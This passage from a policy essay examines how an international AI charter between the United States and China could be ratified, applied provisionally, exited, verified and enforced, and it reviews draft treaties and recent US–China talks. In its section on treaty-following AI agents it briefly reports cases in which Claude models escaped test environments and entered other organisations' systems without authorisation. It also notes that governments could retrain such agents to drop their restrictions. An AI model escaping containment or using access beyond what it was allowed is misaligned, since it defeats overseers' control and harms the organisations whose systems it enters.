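If the charter could take effect without China's ratification, it could restrain the United States while China stayed outside and collected the payoff of 4. If the charter needs both countries, the only way to get the 4 is to ratify and then cheat. The ratification threshold can therefore solve the problem of who goes first, but it can't replace inspections.

Ratifying first is slightly more burdensome than the argument implies. The duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose also applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for entry into force, provided the wait is not too long. A government could reasonably fear that its rival would accuse it of bad faith for starting a large training run in the meantime. The drafters should state which activities remain lawful until the charter takes effect.

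Two named countries could still delay the charter for thirty years, as named countries have delayed the test-ban treaty. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America in 1967, reduced this problem. It set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, so most of the region could begin without waiting for the last governments. With a similar clause in an AI charter, Japan or the EU could accept the rules early, while neither the United States nor China would be bound until the other had ratified.

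### Approval at home

A government that has signed a charter usually needs domestic approval before it can ratify, which adds another point at which ratification can fail. If an American president were 80% likely to submit a charter and the Senate were then 50% likely to approve it, the chance of ratification would be 40%.

Under the Senate's two-thirds rule, a treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. The 34 senators from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7% of the country's people, could block one. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the test-ban treaty, but in 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

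American presidents have two ways to avoid the two-thirds rule. In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress approve the text by simple majority, which is how the United States usually makes trade agreements. In a sole executive agreement, the president relies on powers the office already has. President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement without a vote in Congress, and in 2017 his successor announced that the United States would leave.

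A president acting alone could probably promise to share information about AI risks. He is much less likely to have the power to order a company to stop a training run, or to let Chinese inspectors into its data centre, unless a law grants it. A congressional-executive agreement looks like the best choice, because a single act could approve the charter and supply those powers. Senators would object that arms control belongs in treaties, but in 1972 both houses approved the interim agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile launchers.

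In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify important treaties. It approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after China signed, at a meeting where, according to Xinhua, it also adopted or amended more than fifteen laws. The Communist Party controls the committee, so China could ratify an AI charter very quickly once its leaders had decided to. Russia was nearly as fast, because its prime minister accepted the WAICO agreement by signing a government decree.

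The European Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified the convention twenty months after signing it. It declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which was already law, so ratification required little new legislation. Winning approval for a charter that limited training runs would be much harder.

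Some governments might hold referendums, which would give the charter more public authority, but voters might reject it because they are angry about something else. Referendums in France and the Netherlands rejected the proposed EU constitution. The charter should let each country decide whether to hold a referendum, because requiring one everywhere would almost certainly keep China out, and forbidding them would conflict with some national constitutions.

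China could ratify within weeks and then wait years while the US Senate debated. Chinese leaders would be taking a political risk if they publicly accepted limits that the United States later rejected. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to deposit their ratifications on the same day, as they did with the Paris Agreement.

### Acting before the charter enters into force

Even a quick ratification may be too slow for AI. MacAskill's convention, for example, would have one month to write its treaties, while the fastest agreement in the table took four months to enter into force after its text was settled. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

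Provisional application can last a long time. Governments began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in 1948, and it governed much of world trade on that basis until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application can also create serious obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 an arbitration tribunal held that Russia had been applying it provisionally and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

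An AI charter could use this method for a temporary pause. The United States and China would stop training above a certain scale on the day they adopted the text, and the pause would end after a year unless the charter had entered into force. Without the deadline, governments content with the temporary arrangement would have less reason to ratify the permanent one. Provisional application would still require domestic legal authority. Before the convention met, Congress would have to pass a law authorizing the president to stop private companies from training above that scale.

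Starting with inspections would be easier. In 1996, the test-ban treaty's signatories set up a preparatory commission, which has since built a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, although the treaty was not in force and North Korea had not signed it. A similar commission for AI could train inspectors and test ways of measuring compute while legislatures debated the charter. But the network's main advantage is that its seismic stations can detect an explosion from another country, and AI inspectors would usually need the host government's permission to enter a data centre and find out what it is training.

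## Can states be bound by a text they wrote themselves?

After ratifying an AI charter, the United States and China would have to keep obeying it for years. The American state conventions made obedience easier by disbanding and leaving behind a legislature that could not by itself remove the limits placed on it. But the governments that negotiate a treaty stay in power, and they also ratify it, carry it out, interpret it and decide whether to leave. So Concord's complaint about legislatures that write their own limits applies fairly well to treaties.

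### Why it is hard to bind yourself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A sovereign who makes the laws can repeal any that trouble him, so he obeys them only as long as he chooses to.

In Sieyès's theory of constituent power, the nation makes the constitution and the government has to obey it, so the government is not bound by a text it wrote itself. But Sieyès argued in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789) that the nation cannot bind itself and can change its constitution whenever it likes. An international charter has no such author, because there is no world nation with authority over governments. A country could write the charter into its own constitution, where an ordinary government could not change it, but in the United States that would require ratification by 38 states.

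Elster changed his mind about whether constitutions are a form of self-binding. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the story in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster thought then that a society could similarly protect itself from its own later impulses by adopting a constitution. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had two doubts. The first was that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents and later generations. The second was that a constitution may not hold, because there is usually no one outside the society to enforce it.

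These doubts are weaker against a treaty than against a constitution. The United States would accept limits on its own AI mainly to get limits on China's, and China would do the same, so self-interest is enough of a motive for both. Each would also make its promise to the other, which could refuse to release it from that promise, so Hobbes's point about promises to oneself doesn't apply.

Hobbes also argued that "any reasonable suspicion" voids an agreement when neither side has yet performed and no common power can enforce it. That argument would apply to the United States and China for as long as the charter lasted.

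### Hamilton's answer

The American states had already tried a union that relied on its members' promises. Under the Articles of Confederation, they were legally bound to supply the money and soldiers Congress required, but they treated its demands as recommendations. In *The Federalist 15*, published on 1 December 1787, Alexander Hamilton wrote that some states gave less than their share, the others asked why they should do more than their neighbours, and soon hardly any were contributing. He compared the Articles to the European alliances of the early eighteenth century, which had shown how little anyone can expect from treaties with "no other sanction than the obligations of good faith". Article 26 of the Vienna Convention still requires states to perform their treaties in good faith.

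Hamilton thought the basic mistake was to make laws for governments instead of individuals. A law needs a penalty. A court can penalise a person, but a union can punish a disobedient government only by sending an army. In *The Federalist 16*, he warned that sending one would lead to civil war, since a large state could resist and would probably find allies.

His alternative was for federal law to act directly on citizens through the courts. If a law depends on state legislatures to carry it out, they can defeat it by doing nothing or by acting evasively. If the law reaches citizens directly, a legislature that wants to stop it has to break the Constitution openly, and the public can see who is responsible.

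The Constitution Hamilton was defending already worked this way. Its supremacy clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to apply them even when their own state's law conflicts. Once Rhode Island joined, a federal customs officer could collect duty from a merchant in Providence without the consent of the state legislature that had blocked the impost.

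Independent countries have written at least one treaty that their own courts came to enforce against them. In 1963 a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, challenged a customs duty, arguing that it broke the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. The Community's court held that the treaty gave companies and individuals rights that national courts had to protect. The following year it ruled that Community law took priority over national law, so a government that broke the rules could lose to a private company in its own courts.

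Direct effect worked because national judges mostly accepted it and governments mostly obeyed their judges. A Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce an international charter against the Chinese leadership. Direct effect also did not stop Britain from leaving the European Union in 2020.

### What it cost to stop states leaving

The American Constitution has no clause on secession. When South Carolina left the Union in December 1860, its convention justified the decision with an argument much like Madison's, declaring that the northern states had broken the compact by refusing to return people who had escaped from slavery. Ten more states seceded, and the Civil War that followed killed an estimated 620,000 to 750,000 soldiers.

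The Supreme Court did not rule on whether a state could secede until 1869, four years after the Civil War ended. In *Texas v. White*, Texas wanted to recover federal bonds that its Confederate government had sold. It could sue in the Supreme Court only if it was still a state, and the Court decided by five votes to three that it had never stopped being one. Chief Justice Salmon Chase described "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States", which a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the others.

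The Civil War had settled whether states could leave the Union before Chase ruled on the question. If the Confederacy had won, no judge in Washington could have brought Texas back. Hamilton's design let federal officers enforce ordinary laws for seventy years without fighting the states, but it could not stop eleven states from seceding. No one would send an army to keep the United States or China in an AI charter, so its drafters have to assume that either could leave and plan for it.

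### What the law says about leaving

A state has duties under the Vienna Convention both before a treaty takes effect (Article 18) and afterwards (Article 26), and Article 27 prevents it from using its own law to excuse a breach. If an AI treaty required inspections and Congress refused to let inspectors into American data centres, the United States would still be in breach.

The Vienna Convention also has rules on getting out:

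- **Article 54** lets a state leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree.
- **Article 56** covers treaties without an exit clause. A state cannot leave one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.
- **Article 60**, which Madison's argument about broken treaties would have failed, does let one state suspend its own obligations if a serious breach radically changes every party's position.
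- **Article 62** allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances in agreeing to the treaty, and now face radically different obligations.

For frontier AI, Article 60 is probably the most useful of these. A secret training run by one leading country would change the position of every other party, so the other leading country could suspend its own limits without waiting for a vote. Article 62 is much harder to use. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to abandon a dam project with Slovakia. A government could hardly claim that it had not foreseen rapid progress in AI, since that progress would be the reason for the charter.

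China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. American law makes leaving a treaty easier than joining one. The Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A president could therefore withdraw from an AI charter without Congress, even after 67 senators had approved it.

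In 2023, Congress tried to close this gap for NATO by barring the president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Government lawyers have argued that Congress can't restrict the president's power to withdraw from treaties, and no court has tested the NATO law. A similar clause in the act approving an AI charter would still be worthwhile, because a president who wanted to leave without that consent would have to defy a statute in public.

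A treaty can also bind the United States internationally while having little effect in its courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell dozens of Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. President Bush told state courts to comply. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the judgment was not enforceable domestic law without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it so alone. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. The supremacy clause makes treaties supreme law, but American courts directly apply only those they regard as written to be applied that way, and Congress can override even those with a later statute.

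### When should the limits end?

An AI charter needs a way to end if it succeeds. A cap on training that makes sense while nobody can reliably control powerful AI might do more harm than good once researchers can. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit clauses cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

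Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Deciding when to raise the cap is difficult because the parties need a condition that tracks the real danger and that they can all verify, and these aims conflict. An absence of AI accidents is fairly easy to check, but it would be little evidence about the safety of systems more powerful than the cap allows, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough. That condition would track the danger more closely, but governments might well disagree with the panel about which risks matter and how much risk to accept.

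The paper therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

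A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up and began building, a member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could do this, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Leaving it out would make it harder to persuade governments to join, since they like to keep a way out in case they change their minds about the risks.

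Waiting to write the conditions is sensible, because nobody could write good ones today. The deadline is the weak point, because an extension requires agreement and a government that wanted the limits gone could refuse to renew them. Hamilton saw the same weakness in laws that a state could defeat by not acting. It would be safer for the limits to continue until the parties accepted new conditions, so that a government that objected would have to give notice and leave openly. But one stubborn member could then block any relaxation. Finke suggests that the agreement of a named subset of members might be enough to move to the next phase, which would reduce that risk.

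### When cheating pays

A government that wants to escape the limits may prefer to cheat in secret, because announcing its withdrawal would give its rivals time to react. Finke expects countries to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A country that cheats also risks losing the other side's cooperation.

Suppose cooperation is worth *c* a month to a country. If it cheats, it gets a larger benefit, *b*, until its rival finds out after *d* months. The rival then stops cooperating, and both countries race for *T* months, each worth only *r*. Over the whole period an honest country gets *c*(*d* + *T*), while a cheat gets *bd* + *rT*. Cheating pays if

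*d*(*b* − *c*) > *T*(*c* − *r*).

The left side is what the cheat gains before its rival notices, and the right side is what it loses afterwards. With the made-up values *c* = 5, *b* = 12 and *r* = 1, the cheat gains 7 for each month it goes undetected and loses 4 for each month of the renewed race.

| Months until detection (*d*) | Months of renewed race (*T*) | Gain | Loss | Does cheating pay? |
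|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 28 | 48 | No |
| 8 | 12 | 56 | 48 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 24 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 24 | No |

If the parties fear a twelve-month race, they comply as long as inspectors can detect a violation within about seven months. If the race would last only six months, inspectors have less than three and a half months to detect one.

*T* is how long the rival can keep making a country that cheats worse off, and it is likely to be short for AI. A country that broke an ordinary arms agreement would face years of competition. But a country that used months of undetected cheating to train a system much better than anyone else's might gain a decisive lead, perhaps because the system sped up the country's research or gave it a military advantage. Its rival could then do little to punish it, and the race would end early.

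The leading country is probably closest to such a lead, so it is more tempted. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, China would have good reason to insist on frequent inspections and to expect the United States to resist them.

A fixed term causes a related problem. If the limits expire on a known date, the threat of a renewed race deters less as that date approaches, because the race will resume anyway. With the numbers above and detection after four months, a country that cheats with *m* months left gains 28 and loses 4(*m* − 4). The gain exceeds the loss whenever *m* is less than 11, so countries would have an incentive to cheat during the last eleven months of a five-year agreement. A government that expected its rival to cheat in the final year would also have reason to cheat earlier. A possible two-year extension helps a little, because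 nobody can be sure which year is the last.

Real governments would not know any of these numbers. One that overestimated its chance of a decisive lead might cheat even when cheating would leave it worse off, and one that mistook a permitted data centre for a violation might restart the race. But the inequality is still useful to drafters, who can shorten *d* with better inspections, reduce *b* by setting the cap low enough that a few months of secret work would gain little, and raise *c* by sharing the benefits of AI among members.

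### Laws that bind companies

An AI charter could adopt a modest form of Hamilton's remedy by requiring each member to write the limits into its own law and enforce them against its own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention prohibits, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. An AI executive might ignore a treaty between governments but would take the risk of prison seriously. Repealing the law would require a public vote in the legislature, which rivals would notice.

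National law does much less when the government is cheating. A government could run the prohibited project in a military laboratory or tell prosecutors to ignore violations. In the United States, a court, a congressional committee or an employee might expose the project. In China, the Communist Party controls the prosecutors and the courts, so a domestic law would add little to whatever the leadership had decided. Legislation can therefore handle most private violations, but inspectors from other countries would still have to look for violations by governments.

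The American government has so far settled for voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Trump told reporters that it was "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

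The comparison has some merit, because the accord separates the people who run the safety controls from the people who check them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

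But each company hires its own auditor, and no layer limits how powerful a system a company may train. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The accord also states no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves the companies roughly in the position of Hobbes's sovereign, who can stop obeying his own laws whenever he chooses.

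On 3 December the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the Joint Commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The accord did at least take effect without waiting for Congress, and auditors who learn the work now could later check compliance with a law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and the text allows that laws may follow. Until they do, the accord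 gives China very little reassurance, because an American company could drop its commitments without breaking a treaty or giving the notice a state normally owes before withdrawing from one.

### AI agents that obey treaties

A more speculative idea is to build treaty compliance into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If the treaty prohibited attacks on power grids, for example, an agent would refuse an official's order to break into another country's grid. The treaty would then be enforced when the order is given, instead of through punishment after a breach.

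The article argues that this could overcome three obstacles to agreements on AI. States would need less intrusive monitoring of how their rivals use AI agents, countries would find it harder to break promises to share the benefits of AI, and agents would have less scope to exploit loopholes. Someone would still have to decide what the treaty means in a disputed case. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. The article also proposes making states legally responsible for what their agents do, so a government could not blame a breach on its AI.

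In Elster's terms, the agents would be the crew that refuses to untie Ulysses. But the government owns the agents, so it could retrain one to ignore the treaty, or keep a second, unrestricted agent for the jobs the first one refuses. To rule this out, a rival would have to check which models the government was running and whether anyone had altered them, which could require the same access to data centres that governments are reluctant to give. The proposal might give inspectors less to watch, but states would still need inspectors.

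The technology isn't reliable enough yet either. Anthropic disclosed four cases in 2026 in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A state could not safely base its security on an agent's refusal to break a treaty while developers have trouble keeping agents inside test environments.

Treaty-following agents might still make a secret training run harder. If AI agents did most of the building of new models, and a government's agents refused to work on a prohibited one, the government would first need to find human engineers or remove the agents' restriction. Either would take time and involve more people who might talk, which would reduce the gain from cheating and give inspectors a better chance of discovering the run.

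## Would a convention do better than ordinary treaty negotiation?

Supporters of a convention for AI rely heavily on the success of the 1787 Constitutional Convention. The usual objection is that the thirteen states were already becoming one nation, while the United States and China are armed rivals that would need to inspect each other's data centres. If the objection is right, governments would do better to negotiate limits on AI through ordinary treaty negotiation.

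### Was the Constitution an arms-control agreement?

Two political scientists think the American founding was closer to diplomacy between states than this objection allows. Daniel Deudney (1995) argues in *The Philadelphian system* that the union of 1787–1861 was a "negarchy", an arrangement between anarchy, in which nobody has authority over the members, and hierarchy, in which someone rules them. The federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force, so the union was not a full state, but its members were not independent enough for it to be a state system. It was meant to protect Americans from both war between the states and a despotic central government.

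The constitutional text fits this reading quite well. It forbids a state to keep troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent. But the states kept their militias and appointed the officers, and Congress may not fund an army for more than two years at a time. Madison calculated in *The Federalist 46* that the largest army the country could support would have 25,000 to 30,000 men, against nearly half a million in the militias. The states accepted limits on their own arms from a federal government too weak to conquer them. An AI agreement needs a similar arrangement, because neither the United States nor China would join an organisation strong enough to coerce it.

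*Peace Pact* (Hendrickson 2003) treats the Constitution as an experiment in international cooperation by people who feared war between the states. When the convention ended, Benjamin Franklin was pleased that the result would astonish enemies who expected the states to separate and meet again only for "cutting one another's throats". The fear of war had some basis, since settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had already fought over the Wyoming Valley, which both states claimed. If the delegates were making peace between potential enemies, their success is more relevant to AI than it would be if they were only reorganising a country.

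Deudney's system ended in the Civil War. Seventy years of restraint would be plenty for AI, but the union broke down after the balance between North and South had shifted, and each side in an AI race most fears a sudden shift in the balance of power. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* describes a similar debate among scholars of nuclear weapons. Deudney's proposal relies on mutual restraint and powerful arms-control institutions, while a "Weberian" school thinks only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war. If the Weberians are right about AI too, any charter that leaves the great powers independent will eventually fail, however they negotiate it.

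### What the states already had

According to Deudney, the realist Hans Morgenthau answered this reading by arguing that the founding belonged to the history of a single nation and was unusual only for its scale. Much of the evidence supports Morgenthau.

The American states already had a Congress and an agreement to limit their arms. The Articles of Confederation barred each state from keeping more warships or troops in peacetime than Congress thought necessary, so the Philadelphia delegates inherited their main arms-control rule instead of having to negotiate it. A court set up under the Articles had ruled on the Wyoming Valley dispute in 1782. The states also shared a language and a debt, which Hamilton put at about $54 million in 1790, and creditors throughout the country stood to lose if the union collapsed. The United States and China trade heavily, but nobody in either country holds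 a bond whose repayment depends on the two forming a joint institution.

No American state was strong enough to ignore the others. Virginia, the largest, had 19% of the population in 1790, while the United States today probably has well over half of the computing power that matters for frontier AI. A state could also hardly have raised an army in secret, because merchants and newspapers crossed its borders freely. A training run is easier to hide because it looks much like any other work in a data centre.

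Defenders of the comparison can reply that a shared identity did not prevent war in 1861, after Americans had lived under one government for seven decades. They can add that rivals with little in common have accepted inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors verify this. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

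This is a good answer to the claim that rivals can't limit AI, but it is a poor argument for a convention, because diplomats acting on instructions negotiated the missile treaty, with interruptions, over six years. The early United States is therefore better evidence that separately armed states can live under common limits than that hostile states should use a convention to agree on those limits.

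### A treaty that caps training

Researchers have already drafted agreements that diplomats could start from. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything. The halt could last for decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that such a system would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

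The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on R1's scale.

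The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might do half that in practice, so 16 of them would do about 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes two weeks and one of 10²⁴ takes four years. Someone with a legal number of unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would need years to reach the prohibited scale.

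An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate verification, and each government could also rely on its own intelligence. The coalition would first locate existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. It would track new chips from the factory and then monitor how their owners used them, at first by giving inspectors continuous physical access. States outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and members could go further and disrupt a project that was moving towards superintelligence.

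Limits on chips are not enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. They would therefore ban some AI research and enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This looks like the weakest part of the draft. Interviews are less reliable than counting chips because they can't prove that nobody has had a forbidden idea, and they will catch less as AI systems do more of the research.

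The draft needs only an agreement between two governments, not a convention. Its drafters admit that the political will did not exist when they wrote it. They suggest working toward an agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A treaty that pauses training when tests go badly

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of the models, their security and how the company was run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

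Governments might accept this more readily than a ban because work would continue unless something went wrong. But someone would have to decide what counts as going wrong. In their review of earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also describe model testing as an immature science. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Tests can also overstate danger, according to Righetti, a researcher they cite, because a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help.

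If the network ordered an American company to stop because of a test result that half the experts disputed, the company would fight the order, and its government would probably support it. A fixed cap avoids that dispute but also stops some harmless work. The network also has a political problem, because the paper names institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. Beijing will not let a group of mostly American allies halt a Chinese training run, so China would need to participate fully in the network from the beginning.

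### Principles first, limits later

A framework convention would postpone these arguments, because governments would at first agree only on principles, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols.

This method has worked very well once. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) required almost nothing specific, but the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and made countries cut production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. A two-thirds vote of the parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the cuts on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds even those that voted against it. An AI charter could use the same kind of voting rule to lower a compute cap as algorithms improve. Every member would have consented to the rule in advance, so this would not conflict with the principle that a treaty binds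 only states that accept it.

Climate change is a discouraging precedent for treaty negotiation. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, but its first binding targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992. Ozone depletion was an easier problem because a few companies made the chemicals responsible and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody sells a safe substitute for the most capable model, so the companies would have more to lose than the chemical makers did.

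The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only AI treaty so far to have used the framework method, and governments negotiated it through ordinary diplomacy. A committee worked on it from 2022 to 2024. The council's member states took part, along with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Australia. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part but had no vote. In early 2023, at the request of the United States, the governments moved the drafting into closed meetings, and campaigners could comment only at the wider sessions.

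The main dispute was over private companies. The American delegation wanted the convention to cover public bodies and let each country choose whether to include companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies, but it may use "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's obligations to those companies. Exemptions for defence, national security and unreleased systems loosened the text further.

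The negotiators made these concessions largely to get signatures from countries with large AI industries or strong security interests. The United States signed but has not ratified, so the Europeans still have no binding American commitment despite weakening the text. Elected delegates might have resisted the exemptions, but the American government would then have had even less reason to sign. Protocols could still build on the convention's principles, but any protocol on frontier training would have to cover the research and security work that the convention leaves out.

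### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI but have not negotiated any limits on it. Trump and Xi Jinping's two-day summit in Washington ended on 25 September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

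The United States and China may not agree on what to call the subject of a treaty. The White House said both sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may only be a matter of translation, but a treaty would need one definition that both governments accept.

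On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan did not commit either side to slowing development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

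Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. This goes further than President Biden and Xi's statement in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi agreed to set minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (28 November 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

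Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

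These talks are far from producing an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. A pledge about military operations restricts how governments use AI, whereas a cap on training would restrict what their companies can build. But the talks have given both governments a reason to compare how they test models, which they would have to do before agreeing on any limit that depended on test results.

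### What would a convention add?

A convention could set a deadline, which might push delegates to agree. Diplomats can set deadlines too, but governments usually find it easy to extend their own talks, while delegates whose mandate expires have to produce a text in time or fail. The deadline puts pressure on them only if failure would be embarrassing or damaging. In MacAskill's one-month convention, that pressure would come from a pause in development that ends when the month does, though a company that hoped to resume work would welcome failure.

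A convention could also let countries trade concessions on different subjects. A country that gains little from a cap on training might accept one in return for access to medical AI or a share of the profits. This is an advantage, but ordinary negotiations can offer it too. Trump and Xi already discuss AI alongside tariffs and chips. Between 1973 and 1982, a United Nations conference on the law of the sea produced a broad bargain in which naval powers kept the right to pass through straits and coastal states got economic zones 200 nautical miles wide.

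The same conference also shows the risk of bundling many subjects into one treaty. It took nine years and adopted its text by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against the text, mainly because it disliked the rules on mining the deep seabed, and has never joined. Bundling thus let a dispute over mining keep a great power out of a treaty whose navigation rules it wanted. MacAskill's wide mandate, which runs from weapons to the rights of digital beings, would give the United States and China many more reasons to refuse.

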